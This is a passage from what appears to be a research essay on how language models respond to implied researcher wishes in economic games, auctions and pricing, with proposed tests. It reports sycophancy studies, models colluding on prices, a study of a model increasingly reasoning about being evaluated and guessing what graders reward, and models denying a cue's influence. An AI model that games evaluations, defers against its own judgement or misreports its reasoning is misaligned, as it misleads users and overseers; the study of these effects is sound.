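Much of the gap came from the two players' reactions to each other. When GPT-5.2 played against four simple programs with fixed rules, switching from a paragraph to a bullet list changed its cooperation by 27 points on average. When it plays another copy of itself, one player's defection gives the other a reason to defect in the next round, so the difference can grow. This interaction also enlarged the effect for Claude and Gemini, but reduced it by about 9 points for DeepSeek. The effect of a demand signal could grow in the same way in a repeated game, so a researcher who wants to measure a model's response to the signal itself should begin with a single round or a fixed opponent.

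Effects can also be large against fixed opponents. In an earlier paper, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) report GPT-5.2's earnings against a program that always cooperates. Cooperating earns 3 points and defecting earns 5, so average earnings per round are 3 plus twice the share of rounds in which the model defects. GPT-5.2 earned 2.00 points more per round with the table version of the prompt than with the paragraph version. This is the largest possible difference, so the model must have defected in practically every round with the table and cooperated in practically every round with the paragraph. With the bullet list, it earned 1.46 points less per round than with the table, which implies that it defected in about 27% of rounds.

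The descriptions of the game come closer to a hint about what the researcher wants. One version called the choices "Cooperate fairly" and "Exploit the other person for personal gain", and the earlier paper found that this wording generally raised cooperation. A model could take the moral language to mean that the researcher hopes for fairness. It could also respond to the moral claim itself, since a player who dislikes exploiting people would avoid the second option without a hint from the researcher. Unlike the standard version, the moral version did not name the prisoner's dilemma, so the wording may also have changed whether the models recognised the game.

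### How large would a demand shift have to be?

The effect of rewording gives a rough standard for judging a demand effect. Suppose one study reports 90% cooperation without a signal, and another, which presents the character differently, reports 60% after a negative signal. For GPT-5.2 or Claude Haiku 4.5, the difference in format alone could produce this 30-point gap. A researcher comparing different prompts for these two models could rule out format as the explanation only if the shift were more than about 75 points. For DeepSeek V3.2, the threshold is about 8 points.

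The standard is much less demanding when the researcher adds each signal to the same set of wordings. If cooperation falls from 98% to 90% with the paragraph and from 23% to 15% with the bullet list, the signal has lowered it by 8 points in both formats, even though their cooperation rates are 75 points apart. The uncertainty in the average shift then depends on how much the shift varies from one wording to another. With twenty wordings, many runs of each, and shifts that have a standard deviation of 12 points across wordings, the standard error of the average shift is about 2.7 points, so a shift of 8 points would be clearly distinguishable from zero.

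The starting level still limits how large a shift the researcher can observe. With the plain paragraph, GPT-5.2 already cooperated in 98.2% of rounds, so a request for more cooperation could add at most 1.8 points. With the bullet list, it could add up to 77 points. A researcher might conclude that the model doesn't respond to requests to cooperate after testing only the paragraph, or that it is very responsive after testing only the list. The results should give the starting level and both shifts for each format, along with the average.

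## How far do implied wishes move bids?

In a dictator game, a player who gives away half the money may simply like equal shares, so nobody can tell how much he sacrifices by giving more when a researcher asks. In a second-price auction, a bidder's best bid is what the item is worth to her. If a researcher's wish moves her bid away from that value, the expected profit she gives up can be calculated.

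### The price of obeying

Suppose the item is worth 60 points to the bidder, the highest permitted bid is 100, and a single computer rival is equally likely to bid any amount from 0 to 100. A bid of b wins whenever the rival bids less, and the profit is then 60 minus the rival's bid. The expected profit is

(60b − b²/2) / 100

The bidder's expected profit is 18 points if she bids 60, and 16 points if she bids either 80 or 40. Bidding 80 instead of 60 changes the outcome only when the rival bids between 60 and 80, which happens one time in five. She then wins at a price above 60 and loses 10 points on average, so her expected profit falls by 2 points. Bidding 40 lowers it by the same amount, because one time in five she misses a purchase that would have earned her an average of 10 points.

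Now the researcher adds a strong signal, "You will do us a favor if you bid more than you normally would". Let w be the number of points that complying is worth to the bidder for each point she adds to her bid. This is the pull of the researcher's wishes from the model by de Quidt and colleagues, measured in profit. The bidder maximises

(60b − b²/2) / 100 + w · b

The best bid satisfies (60 − b)/100 + w = 0, so b = 60 + 100w. A bidder who bids 80 therefore behaves as if pleasing the researcher were worth 0.2 points of profit for each extra point bid.

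Moving the bid from 60 to b lowers profit by (b − 60)²/200 points, so a shift of 5 loses an eighth of a point, while a shift of 40 loses 8 points. A model that moves its bid by 5, even in every run, has shown little willingness to sacrifice profit.

The loss from shifting a bid also depends on the number of rivals. With two rivals who bid in the same way, raising the bid by 20 loses about 2.9 points and lowering it by 20 loses about 1.9. The implied weights are 0.32 and 0.16 respectively, so equal shifts up and down would no longer mean equal willingness to comply. Using a single computer rival avoids this problem and also ensures that the bidder isn't trying to help or hurt another player.

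The weight is meaningful only if the model trades profit against the favour. The researcher can check this by making each point of profit count ten times as much and keeping the request the same. A bidder with a weight of 0.2 would then bid only 62. A model that bids 80 at both stake levels is probably treating the favour as an order or ignoring the payoffs.

A limited search found no published study that gave language models demand signals in an auction. The closest evidence comes from studies that changed auction prompts for other reasons.

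### How models bid when nobody expresses a wish

Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, ran auctions with three bidders played by the same model. They told every bidder that its "top priority" was to maximise its expected profit. In second-price auctions with private values, the average error was 8.7% of the average correct bid for GPT-4o, 9.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 3.0% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. It was 0.2% for GPT-5-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, and 55% for the small Llama-3-8B.

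These errors often went in the opposite direction from people's. In an earlier laboratory experiment by Kagel and Levin, 67% of human bids were above the bidder's value and 6% were below it. When their bids missed the value by more than 2%, GPT-4o bid too low 81% of the time and Gemini always did. Claude usually bid too high, as people do.

A researcher who tested only a negative signal on GPT-4o might mistake its ordinary underbidding for a response to the signal. The plans that models wrote before bidding in *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) suggest a different cause. Across the four models tested, the most common plan was to bid just below the item's value to keep a profit margin. That makes sense in a first-price auction, where the winner pays her own bid, but it is a mistake in a second-price auction, where she pays the second-highest bid. GPT-4o planned to bid below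 its value in 66% of first-price auctions and 68% of second-price auctions, so it seems to have used the same strategy in both.

Describing the auction differently, without changing its rules, can change how far bids are from the correct amount. Shah and colleagues told bidders to imagine a clock raising the price and to think of their sealed bid as the point at which they would drop out. The shortfall in GPT-4o's average bid shrank from 12% to 6% of the average value, and the share of its bids within 2% of the correct amount rose from 28% to 45%. Gemini's share of such bids fell from 62% to 37%. Claude's average bid went from slightly too high to slightly too low.

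The clock description moved GPT-4o's average bid by about 6% of the average value, even though it expresses no hope for higher or lower bids. A demand signal that moved bids by a similar amount would be hard to interpret without a neutral sentence for comparison.

Actual changes to the rules had larger effects. When Shah and colleagues replaced the sealed bid with a real sequence of decisions to stay or leave as the price rose, GPT-4o's error fell from 10.7% to less than 1%. In a simulated eBay-style auction, the winner made the decisive bid in the last scheduled period in 19 of 30 auctions when the closing time was fixed, but in only 2 of 30 when late bids extended the auction. Models can respond to the structure of an auction as well as to its wording.

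A demand test should avoid auctions in which the item has the same unknown value for everyone. The bidder who overestimates the value most tends to win these auctions, and even GPT-5-mini made average errors of 15% to 30%. *How LLMs Reshape Equilibrium* also found that ChatGPT and DeepSeek bid too aggressively in them when their estimates were high. Errors that large would make a small response to the researcher's wish hard to detect.

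### Personas and leading questions

Zhu and colleagues tried twenty changes to the prompt for a second-price auction with three bidders and values from 0 to 49 dollars. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B. The table gives the average distance between the bid and the item's value for six of the changes.

| Addition to the prompt | Error without it | Error with it |
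|---|---|---|
| Lays out what happens if the bidder wins or loses | $3.20 | $1.29 |
| Explains that the bid decides whether you win, not what you pay | $3.20 | $1.95 |
| Says that all bidders are rational and asks if they would converge on one strategy | $3.16 | $2.13 |
| Asks what other bidders will do and whether this affects what you should do | $3.16 | $3.93 |
| Assigns a dislike of risk | $3.20 | $4.71 |
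| Assigns a taste for risk | $3.20 | $3.49 |

All of these differences are uncertain. The tests that support most of them treat separate batches of runs as independent, and the effects are not significant in a stricter check that treats each model as one observation. This check is hard to pass with only four models, but the results may not extend to other models.

The risk personas come closest to opposite demand signals. Zhu and colleagues told a risk-averse bidder that it would pay $4 for a coin toss worth nothing or $10, and a risk-seeking bidder that it would pay $6. Neither preference should affect the bid, because bidding one's value is best for anyone who prefers more money to less. Yet the risk-averse persona increased average underbidding from $2.67 to $4.71, and the risk-seeking persona led Claude to overbid by an average of $8.40.

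The models gave up profit to act in ways that seemed to suit the character. But a persona is an explicit instruction about whom to play, and a model could wrongly believe that a cautious person ought to bid less. The result shows that irrelevant text about risk can move bids by several dollars, but it doesn't show that a researcher's implied wishes would.

The question about other bidders is more like a hint. It ends by asking whether their behaviour affects "what you should do", and a cooperative reader might think the researcher expects a yes, although the correct answer is no. All four models bid less accurately after reading this question. By contrast, asking whether all rational bidders would converge on one strategy suggests that such a strategy exists, and bids became more accurate after that question.

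Both results fit Zizzo's cognitive demand, in which a participant uses cues to work out a sensible response. They also fit the simpler explanation that each question directs the model to a different line of reasoning. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher could keep the question about other bidders and add that she expects their behaviour to make no difference.

### When the model sets the price

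In *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy*, Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025) had each model act as an auction seller for 60 rounds and choose a reserve price, the lowest price at which it would sell. Without any instruction about risk, the average reserve was 23 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 18 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 16 for GPT-4o, compared with 27 for people. When Feng and colleagues told the models to seek or avoid risk, their behaviour changed predictably but remained less varied than people's.

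A seller, unlike a bidder, has good reason to consider risk. A lower reserve price makes a sale more likely, so a cautious seller may prefer it even if it reduces average profit. A model that lowers its reserve when told to avoid risk could therefore be choosing correctly for a risk-averse seller rather than following the researcher's implied wishes.

Following a wish about the reserve might also reduce earnings very little. The models earned between 33.0 and 34.5 points per round and people earned 32.8, although their average reserves differed by as much as 11 points. If a researcher's wishes moved a reserve by that much, the shift could look large but be almost no evidence that the model is willing to give up profit.

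*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reports that small differences in instructions changed prices in a simulated market. Two copies of GPT-4 set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. Both prompts made the user's long-run profit the top priority. One then repeated that the model should not undermine profitability. The other encouraged "risky or aggressive options" for gathering data and added that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales.

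With a production cost of 1, the demand formula implies a price of about 1.47 if each firm competes for its own profit in a single period, and about 1.92 if one owner controls both firms. In the last 50 periods, prices averaged 1.69 with the prompt that mentioned lower prices. They were significantly higher, sometimes above 1.92, with the prompt that repeated the profit goal. When Fish and colleagues gave that prompt to GPT-5.2 in 2026, the average was still about 1.79.

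The sentence about lower prices probably taught the model nothing new, because models with the other prompt consistently agreed, when asked, that undercutting a competitor increases sales. The sentence may instead have suggested that the user favoured lower prices, or just brought undercutting to mind. The encouragement to take risks could also have mattered.

Fish and colleagues also told the model to prefer early profits to later ones, which in theory should weaken the reason to keep prices high. But the average price hardly changed, at 1.685 compared with 1.689, and the model's written plans were 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars. They speculate that mentioning the future, even to make it less important, led the model to consider it more. A negative demand signal could similarly backfire by drawing attention to the behaviour it discourages.

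Fish and colleagues also shifted prices by replacing the model's notes to itself. Notes about avoiding a price war raised the next price by 0.039, and notes about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. Each shift was about 5% of the markup that a single owner of both firms would charge. The table shows that each kind of note had a larger effect when it went against the tendency of the original prompt.

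| Replacement notes | Prompt that repeats the profit goal | Prompt that mentions lower prices |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid a price war | +0.020 | +0.058 |
| Undercut the competitor | −0.050 | −0.025 |

Under De Quidt and colleagues' model, demand signals should follow the same pattern, because a signal that confirms what a participant already suspects changes little. But in Fish and colleagues' experiment, the text appeared as the language model's own plan, not as someone else's wish. They also erased the language model's other notes each time, which may have contributed to the shifts.

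They found similar results in first-price auctions, where bidders collude by keeping their bids low. In both settings, the profit a model gives up by following the researcher's implied wishes depends on how its rival responds. When both firms' prompts repeated the profit goal, the firms earned nearly as much as a monopolist, but a firm with that prompt earned less than a rival whose prompt mentioned lower prices.

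### Telling compliance from a mistake

In the example with one rival, a model might bid 55 with no signal for an item worth 60. If a positive signal raises its bid to 65, its expected profit stays the same, because both bids are 5 away from the best bid of 60. Raising the bid by 20 would reduce its expected profit by 1 point, while lowering it by 20 would reduce it by 3. A researcher who assumed the model had started at 60 would calculate a loss of 2 points for either change of 20.

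The average error probably hid a large response to the risk-seeking persona that Zhu and colleagues assigned. The persona raised the average across the four models only from $3.20 to $3.49, even though Claude overbid by $8.40. If each model counts equally, the other three must have had an average error below $1.90, compared with about $3.60 before. They had been bidding too low, so bidding higher brought them closer to the correct bid. A demand test should therefore report whether bids rose or fell, as well as how far they were from the item's value.

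Testing several values can also help show whether a model has misunderstood the auction. With one rival and a weight of 0.2, the formula predicts a bid of 50 for an item worth 30 and 80 for an item worth 60, which is 20 above the item's value in both cases. A model that mistakenly uses the standard first-price rule for one rival would bid half the value, or 15 and 30. If a model bids 30 for the item worth 60 after both the positive and the negative signal, it has probably misunderstood the auction.

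Newer models can make this mistake too. Claude Sonnet 5 bid exactly its value under the ordinary description used by Zhu and colleagues. When they described the payment as a "price to win" equal to the highest bid by anyone else, its average error rose to $8.70. In its plans, it often derived the correct formula for a first-price auction, although this was a second-price auction. Gemini 2.5 Flash also became less accurate, but GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini did not.

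The plans are a less reliable guide to what caused a shift. Telling models that a bid decides whether they win, not what they pay, made their bids more accurate, but a keyword search found that point in none of the 600 plans they wrote afterward. A model could likewise change its bid because of a researcher's wish without mentioning the wish in its plan.

GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini are the best candidates for a direct test, since their average error was zero to the nearest cent across nearly 2,000 sealed bids. If asking for a higher bid as a favour raised either model's bid from 60 to 80, an existing bidding error could not explain the change. The researcher would still need to show that the model bid 60 after a neutral sentence and below 60 when she asked for a lower bid.

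## What does the size of the shift reveal about motives?

Two hypothetical models play the dictator game with 100 dollars. Each gives 50 dollars with no signal, 30 after a negative signal and 70 after a positive one, and both fully believe the signals. Both therefore have a sensitivity of 40 dollars, although only one has latent demand.

The first model infers nothing about the researcher's wishes from the ordinary instructions, so its natural gift is 50 dollars. The second has a natural gift of 40 dollars, but it takes the instructions as a weak sign that she wants generosity. Its belief is one third on the scale from −1 to 1 that de Quidt and colleagues use. Certainty that she wants less would lower its gift by 10 dollars. Certainty that she wants more would raise it by 30, so a belief of one third adds 10 and brings the gift to 50.

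A researcher who sees only the three averages can't tell these models apart. If she assumes equal responses up and down, she will estimate both natural gifts at 50 dollars, which is 10 dollars too high for the second model. Uneven responses are realistic, since people in the dictator game also changed their gifts much more when asked to give more than when asked to give less.

When the response is roughly a straight line,

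latent demand effect ≈ β · E[h | hᴸ]

where β is again the strength of the response and E[h | hᴸ] is the model's belief after reading only the ordinary instructions. Sensitivity gives an estimate of β but no information about that belief. If β is close to zero, the effect is small whatever the model believes, so a small sensitivity can rule out a large demand effect, as long as the model understood and believed the signals. A large sensitivity shows only that a demand effect was possible. It also leaves open why β is large.

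### What could lie behind a large shift

A rise from 50 to 70 dollars could mean the model was trying to please the researcher. The model could also have taken her sentence as an instruction, used it as a clue to a sensible answer, or written what an obliging participant in a story about an experiment would do.

A tendency to please could plausibly come from human feedback. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for helpfulness. People were somewhat more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views, but they also favoured truthful answers, and no single feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points. The researchers also asked five assistants of the time for feedback on arguments, poems and mathematical solutions that the user claimed to like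 or dislike. The feedback was more positive when the user claimed to like the text. The researchers measured the difference between the two conditions, which has the same form as sensitivity.

Instruction following can look much like sycophancy. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, treat sycophancy as a threat to studies that use models as simulated participants, and suggest it may explain why GPT-4, unlike people, followed the line "you need to trust the other player". But that line is an instruction, so a model with no tendency to please might follow it too.

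The model could also be using the wish as information, which is what Zizzo calls purely cognitive demand. Sycophancy researchers face the same ambiguity with factual questions. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, point out that a model may change its answer because it gives in without evidence or because the user has given it useful evidence. *BASIL* (2025) separates the two by comparing a model's changes of belief with those that probability theory would justify. Bids in a second-price auction also have a standard of correctness, which gifts in a dictator game lack.

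Evidence for role-play comes from a study close to a two-sided demand test. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between two groups of people, such as which to save from death. They compared choices with no cue, with a cue towards one group, and with the matching cue towards the other. One pair of cues described what "a helpful and thoughtful AI assistant" would choose. In an extreme case, a test of age stereotypes, this cue changed DeepSeek's rate of choosing one group from 47% to 2% or 95%, depending on the cue's direction. The cue doesn't mention what the user wants, but a model playing the part of a good assistant would still have reason to respond to it.

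*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) reserves the term "sycophancy" for responses that follow a user's cue at the expense of honest or independent judgement, so not every shift towards a wish qualifies. A player who gives 70 dollars because someone hoped for it has not misreported anything, but a model that works out the correct bid and then abandons it to please the user comes closer to the definition.

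### What could lie behind a small one

A model that gives 50 dollars after every signal may have a stable preference for equal shares, or post-training may have given it a norm that a polite request can't overcome. These explanations differ only slightly, because post-training may have produced the preference too. But a norm against selfishness should make the model resist requests for selfish play more than requests for fair play. The model may also have missed the signal, noticed and resisted it, or already been giving the amount the researcher wanted.

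A small shift can also come from a general reluctance to respond to new information. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, added suggested answers to exam questions. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78% of the time, which makes Opus 5 look more independent. But when a credible source offered a correction that the models should have accepted, Opus 5 accepted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5.

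A demand test can check for this by changing the payoffs. If the researcher triples every dollar given to the recipient, a player who starts with 100 dollars and wants equal final amounts should give 25 and keep 75. A model that still gives 50 might have some other preference, but if it doesn't respond to the demand signals, that would be weaker evidence that it acts independently of the researcher.

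### Tests and predictions

Five comparisons help distinguish between interpretations of a large shift. The predictions below assume that the model understands the signal and that its starting choice leaves room to shift in the signalled direction.

| Test | Wish to please | Following an instruction | Inference about the task | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make compliance cost more | Shift shrinks | Shift stays the same | Shift shrinks if the model can work out the best choice | Shift shrinks if the character would care about the cost |
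| Attribute the wish to a stranger | Little shift if the stranger won't see the answer | Little shift, since the stranger has no authority | Shift depends on how much the stranger knows about the task | Shift depends on what the character would do for a stranger |
| Have the user and the study's designer wish for opposite things | Model follows whoever will see the answer | Model follows whoever has more authority | Model follows whoever knows more about the task | Model follows whoever the character would obey |
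| Compare signals for fair and selfish play | Similar shifts | Similar shifts | Smaller shift towards what the model had already guessed | Larger shift towards what suits the character |
| Compare the model before and after post-training | Shift appears mainly afterwards | Shift appears mainly afterwards | Shift is already present before | Shift is already present before |

No single test distinguishes all four readings. Raising the stakes, as in the auction where each point of profit counts ten times as much, mainly identifies instruction following. Comparing training stages separates the first two readings from the last two, but a researcher would still need to vary the stakes to tell whether a model is trying to please or following instructions.

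Comparing fair and selfish play requires a baseline from which the model can move in either direction. A model that already gives half can't become much fairer. If a model gives 25 of 100 dollars with no signal, the researcher can ask for an equal split in one condition and for nothing in the other, and each request is 25 dollars from the baseline.

Small shifts call for different checks.

| Reading of a small shift | Prediction that sets it apart |
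|---|---|
| Stable preference | The model makes similar choices in disguised versions of the game and responds sensibly to changed payoffs |
| Strong trained norm | Signals for selfish play move the model less than signals for fair play, with a smaller difference before post-training |
| Already at the wished level | The opposite signal produces a large shift |
| Signal unnoticed | In a separate conversation, the model can't identify the researcher's wish |
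| Signal resisted | The model identifies the wish but moves the other way, or follows the same wish in other words |

### Who holds the wish, and how far it goes

Shapira and colleagues ran several of these comparisons on factual questions, using two GPT-5.6 models and two Claude models. The researchers added a claim that supported a wrong answer and varied who made it. The models followed an expert or reference work much more often than they followed the user. When the user and a trustworthy source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source. These results favour inference over a wish to please as the explanation, although the models followed the user more often than they followed a neutral third party who offered no more support.

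The researchers also varied whether the user would see the answer and could reply, or only an independent grader would see it. The user's false belief shifted the models' answers by about the same amount in both conditions. This is evidence against a simple wish for the user's approval, but the prompts in both conditions included a statement that the score depended only on factual correctness, which may have reduced any tendency to please the user when the user was watching.

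A dictator-game version could leave out the scoring rule. Both prompts would say that the researcher hopes for large gifts. One would add that she will read each answer, and the other that a program will record only the total and she will never see individual gifts. If the shift were much larger when she reads the answers, the audience would matter. If the two shifts were equal, the model would probably be treating her hope as information or an instruction.

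The wording of the wish should also give the model as little evidence as possible about what the task requires. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) includes a useful example, "For reasons of my own, I'm really hoping the answer is", followed by one of the options. A researcher could similarly write that, for reasons of her own, she is hoping for larger gifts. The phrase makes it less likely that her hope reflects what the task requires, though a model could still treat it as a polite request.

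*Beyond Sycophancy* (Wang and Koch, 2026) studied how far models will follow a view different from their own. Eight models answered moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale and then read an argument for another position. When that position was one or two points away, the models typically closed 30% to 50% of the gap. When it was at least four points away, they closed only 7% to 24%. If the models shifted for the sake of agreement itself, there would be little reason for distance to matter so much.

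In the dictator game, the researcher could say she hopes the model will give exactly 60 dollars in one condition and exactly 95 in another. A model that treats her hope as an order should give the stated amount each time. A model with a preference of its own might go from 50 to 54 in the first condition and hardly any higher in the second. This prediction is tentative because Wang and Koch supplied arguments and reminded each model of its earlier answer, whereas a demand signal gives no reasons.

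The reminder matters because models also respond to claims about their own previous answers. When Wang and Koch presented a position GPT-4o had not favoured as its own previous answer, it preferred that position to its original one in 91% of trials. This fell to 44% when they attributed the position to the user and 17% when they attributed it to another AI. Newer models showed smaller differences. A shift towards a supposed previous answer could therefore reflect consistency with the conversation as well as deference to the user.

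### The same wish in different words

In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) tested 106 models on personal decisions, such as what to name a cat, and found that phrasing could reverse the response. Some prompts asked whether Luna was the better name, some ended with "Luna is the better choice, right?", and some said that the user had already settled on Luna and asked if it was the better choice. If a model were only trying to satisfy the user's wishes, phrasing should matter little once the wish was clear.

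The version with "right?" lowered agreement by 7.1 percentage points on average, and newer models resisted it more than older ones. The statement that the user had settled on the name raised agreement by 24 points on average, and raised it in 105 of the 106 models. For GPT-5.6 Luna, "right?" lowered agreement by 28 points and the statement raised it by 48. Both versions revealed the same preference, so neither a general wish to please nor a general resistance to pressure explains the pattern. The model may have learned to resist a particular form of question.

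A demand test that used only one phrase could therefore misclassify a model. Parikh also found that the neutral wording affected the apparent direction of the response. "Right?" lowered agreement by 1.4 points when the neutral question named both options, but by 17.0 points when the neutral question was whether the user should go with one of them. Sensitivity is less exposed to this problem because it compares the two signals with each other, without using the no-signal condition.

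Blandfort and colleagues found more direct resistance in life-saving choices, where 17.7% of the statistically significant effects went in the opposite direction from the cue. These backfires were about twice as common when the cue opposed a model's initial preference as when the cue supported it. They were most common when the cue was a survey result or a vague claim about what people tend to prefer, which resembles a weak signal more than a request for a favour.

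These reversals can make the average shift misleadingly small. If a positive signal raises gifts by 20 dollars in half the paraphrases and lowers them by 20 dollars in the other half, the average shift is zero even though every answer has changed. The researcher needs the results for each paraphrase to tell such reversals from a stable preference.

Opposite cues can also reveal preferences that don't show up without a cue. In the life-saving task, the two cues had significantly different effects in about 44% of the conditions that began near an even split. In a test of stereotypes about income, models initially linked bad traits with poorer people 68% of the time, yet cues against the stereotype worked much better than cues that reinforced it, as we would expect if the models had been trained not to stereotype. Similarly, a fairness norm in the dictator game might make a model easier to move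 towards equality than away from it.

### When there is no right answer to defend

Models seem to give in to pressure much more readily when a question has no correct answer. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026), Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues asked eight models a question, then spent three more turns pressing them to accept a particular answer. By the end, the models had accepted 1.3% of false claims about well-established facts, 29.7% of wrong answers to hard logic puzzles, and 13.1% of positions on contested policies. They endorsed 77.0% of the personal choices that users proposed.

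When models gave way on puzzles, it was often because they couldn't check the answer. They gave way in 35.5% of conversations about hard puzzles they couldn't solve, but in only 3.5% of conversations about puzzles they could. At maximum reasoning effort, neither Claude Sonnet 5 nor GPT-5.6 Luna accepted a single wrong answer to a reasoning problem. Sonnet 5's endorsement of personal choices fell from 44.2% to 25.2%, while Luna's barely changed, from 91.0% to 89.6%.

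Shifts in the dictator game could be large because no gift is correct, but a gift also affects another player, so a norm of fairness could restrain the model. The personal choices mostly concerned the user's own life, where no comparable norm would restrain it. An auction is closer to a logic puzzle. If more reasoning removed the shift in bids but not the shift in gifts, the shift in bids probably came from uncertainty about the best bid.

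Yang and colleagues also found that extra pressure made almost no difference. Repeating the suggested answer alone led to acceptance in 15.0% of conversations, compared with 12.9% when the user added fallacious arguments and 13.2% when the user added emotion. This doesn't conflict with Parikh's result, because these additions came before the same repeated claim, whereas Parikh changed the form of the request itself. The finding suggests that adding emotion to a strong signal would have little effect, but not that "we expect" and "you will do us a favor" would have equal effects.

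### Before and after post-training

Yao and colleagues compared 13 versions of open models, from base models, which have had no post-training, to the released assistants. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with and without a sentence suggesting an answer. Every base model already shifted towards the suggested answer, and shifted more when the suggestion came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. Across ten comparisons of different suggestions, the same suggestion had the larger effect on both the base and released models in 196 of 200 cases.

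Much of this effect came from mentioning an option at all. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" moved the models at least half as much as a professor's statement that B was correct, and at most equally. A demand test that asks for a particular gift should therefore include a sentence that mentions the amount without expressing a wish, such as "One possible gift is 70 dollars". If this moves the model as much as "We hope that you will give 70 dollars", the wish had no additional effect.

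When the user replied that an answer didn't seem right, the base models usually kept it, but the released models, which had been post-trained, often gave it up, even when they had strongly favoured it. When the user named a different answer, several released models abandoned confident answers almost as readily as uncertain ones. Yao and colleagues interpret this as compliance, because someone weighing evidence should need more of it to give up a confident answer.

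Post-training also made models more confident, which complicates a comparison of shifts. Yao and colleagues measure a model's initial lead for its own answer over the suggested one as

gap₀ = log p₀(own answer) − log p₀(suggested answer)

and define the push of a suggestion as the amount by which it reduces this lead. The suggested answer can overtake only if the push is at least as large as gap₀. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Human-like Social Compliance in Large Language Models*, propose a similar rule, in which a model complies when the pull of a social cue exceeds the lead of the correct answer.

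Suppose a base model chooses an equal split over a selfish one 60% of the time, and a signal lowers this to 40%. The push is the drop in log-odds, log(0.6/0.4) − log(0.4/0.6), or about 0.81. If the post-trained model starts at 98%, the same push lowers its rate only to 95.6%, a shift of 2.4 percentage points instead of 20. A researcher comparing training stages should therefore report the push as well as the change in choices.

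The training stage at which a shift appears may help to distinguish following instructions from seeking approval. Developers often begin post-training with example answers and then train the model on comparisons between better and worse ones. If the shift grows in the first stage, that would suggest instruction following, while growth in the second would fit a tendency to seek approval. The evidence is mixed. Among Yao and colleagues' models, Tülu 3 gave way to objections most after training on examples and less after training on comparisons, whereas OLMo 2 gave way more at each stage. In Parikh's study, training on comparisons raised the effect of a stated preference on a larger OLMo model from 19 to 42 points.

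### Does a model have motives at all?

It may be a mistake to describe models as wanting to please. In *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) argue that sycophancy means seeking someone's approval, while the usual tests measure only changes in output. They suggest neutral terms such as "response alignment". *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) similarly argues that in conformity experiments, telling a model what other people think changes the probability of words that express agreement, but that change doesn't show that the model needs to belong or cares about its status.

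These objections count against inferring feelings from a shift of 20 dollars, but they don't make the readings equivalent. "Wish to please" can describe a shift that depends on who will see the answer and shrinks as compliance costs more, while "following an instruction" can describe one that depends on authority and not on cost. A researcher can test for either pattern and learn which changes to the prompt are likely to distort her experiment.

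Perhaps no human motive describes the pattern well. Parikh's models often agreed with a stated preference but resisted the same preference in a question ending with "right?". For a model like that, a list of the phrases that affect it would be a better guide than any single motive.

Pleasing and inference may also rely on some of the same mechanisms inside the model, even when their effects can be distinguished in experiments. When Shapira and colleagues removed a very small set of internal weights that supported deference to users' false claims, the models deferred less to users but also became less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources. Their other abilities remained largely intact.

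### Guessing what an evaluation rewards

A model may be following the wishes of someone the prompt never mentions, such as whoever grades its answers. Models learn from text that describes how developers test and reward AI systems. In reinforcement learning, a developer strengthens behaviour that scores well, and a model may sometimes score better by guessing what the grader wants than by concentrating on the task. Training would then strengthen the habit of guessing. On this argument, a model could develop the habit without desiring reward, just as a student can learn to write for the examiner without caring about the marks.

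OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception in AI systems, examined an experimental model at two points in its training. The share of runs in which the model's written reasoning discussed being evaluated rose from 2.0% at the first point to 20.6% at the second. In some runs, the reasoning included speculation about which answer the scoring would reward. The increase fits the argument, but it concerns only one model, and some of the same behaviour could come from a model pursuing a hidden goal of its own.

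In economic games, this can make a small sensitivity to the researcher's signals less reassuring than usual. A model that would naturally give 20 dollars in the dictator game might give 50 because it thinks the game is a test of fairness. If the researcher says that she hopes for smaller gifts, the model treats this as part of the test and gives 48. If she says that she hopes for larger ones, it gives 52. Her bounds are narrow but exclude the natural gift of 20, because her signals never changed the model's belief that it was being tested for fairness.

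One way to test whether a model is seeking a high score is to have the grader and the user favor different choices. A prompt could say that an automatic grader gives higher scores for keeping more money, while the user hopes for generosity, and a second prompt could reverse the two. A model that follows the grader in both cases is responding to the evaluation more than to the user. The researcher would still need to increase what the model must give up for a high score, since the model might simply read the scoring rule as an instruction.

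### What written reasoning can show

A model's own explanation of what caused a shift can be misleading. After some of the choices in their study, Blandfort and colleagues asked the models whether anything in the prompt had tried to influence them and whether it had worked. In 78% of trials from significant backfires, the model correctly identified the cue but denied that it had affected the choice.

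Some of those denials could be true even though the cue changed the overall rate. Suppose a model chooses one group 40% of the time without a cue and 60% of the time after a cue meant to discourage that choice. The cue might be responsible for only 20 of every 60 such choices, and the model would have made the other 40 anyway. The models also didn't always deny the cue's influence. In 92% of DeepSeek's few backfire trials on the life-saving task, its answer was that the cue had affected its choice.

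Those answers came after the choice. Reasoning that a model writes before choosing can influence the choice, so "the researchers want generosity, so I should give more" is better evidence of a demand effect when written before the choice than after it. Even then, the model might have given the same amount without writing it. The bidding plans that left out the decisive explanation also suggest that a model can respond to a cue it never mentions.

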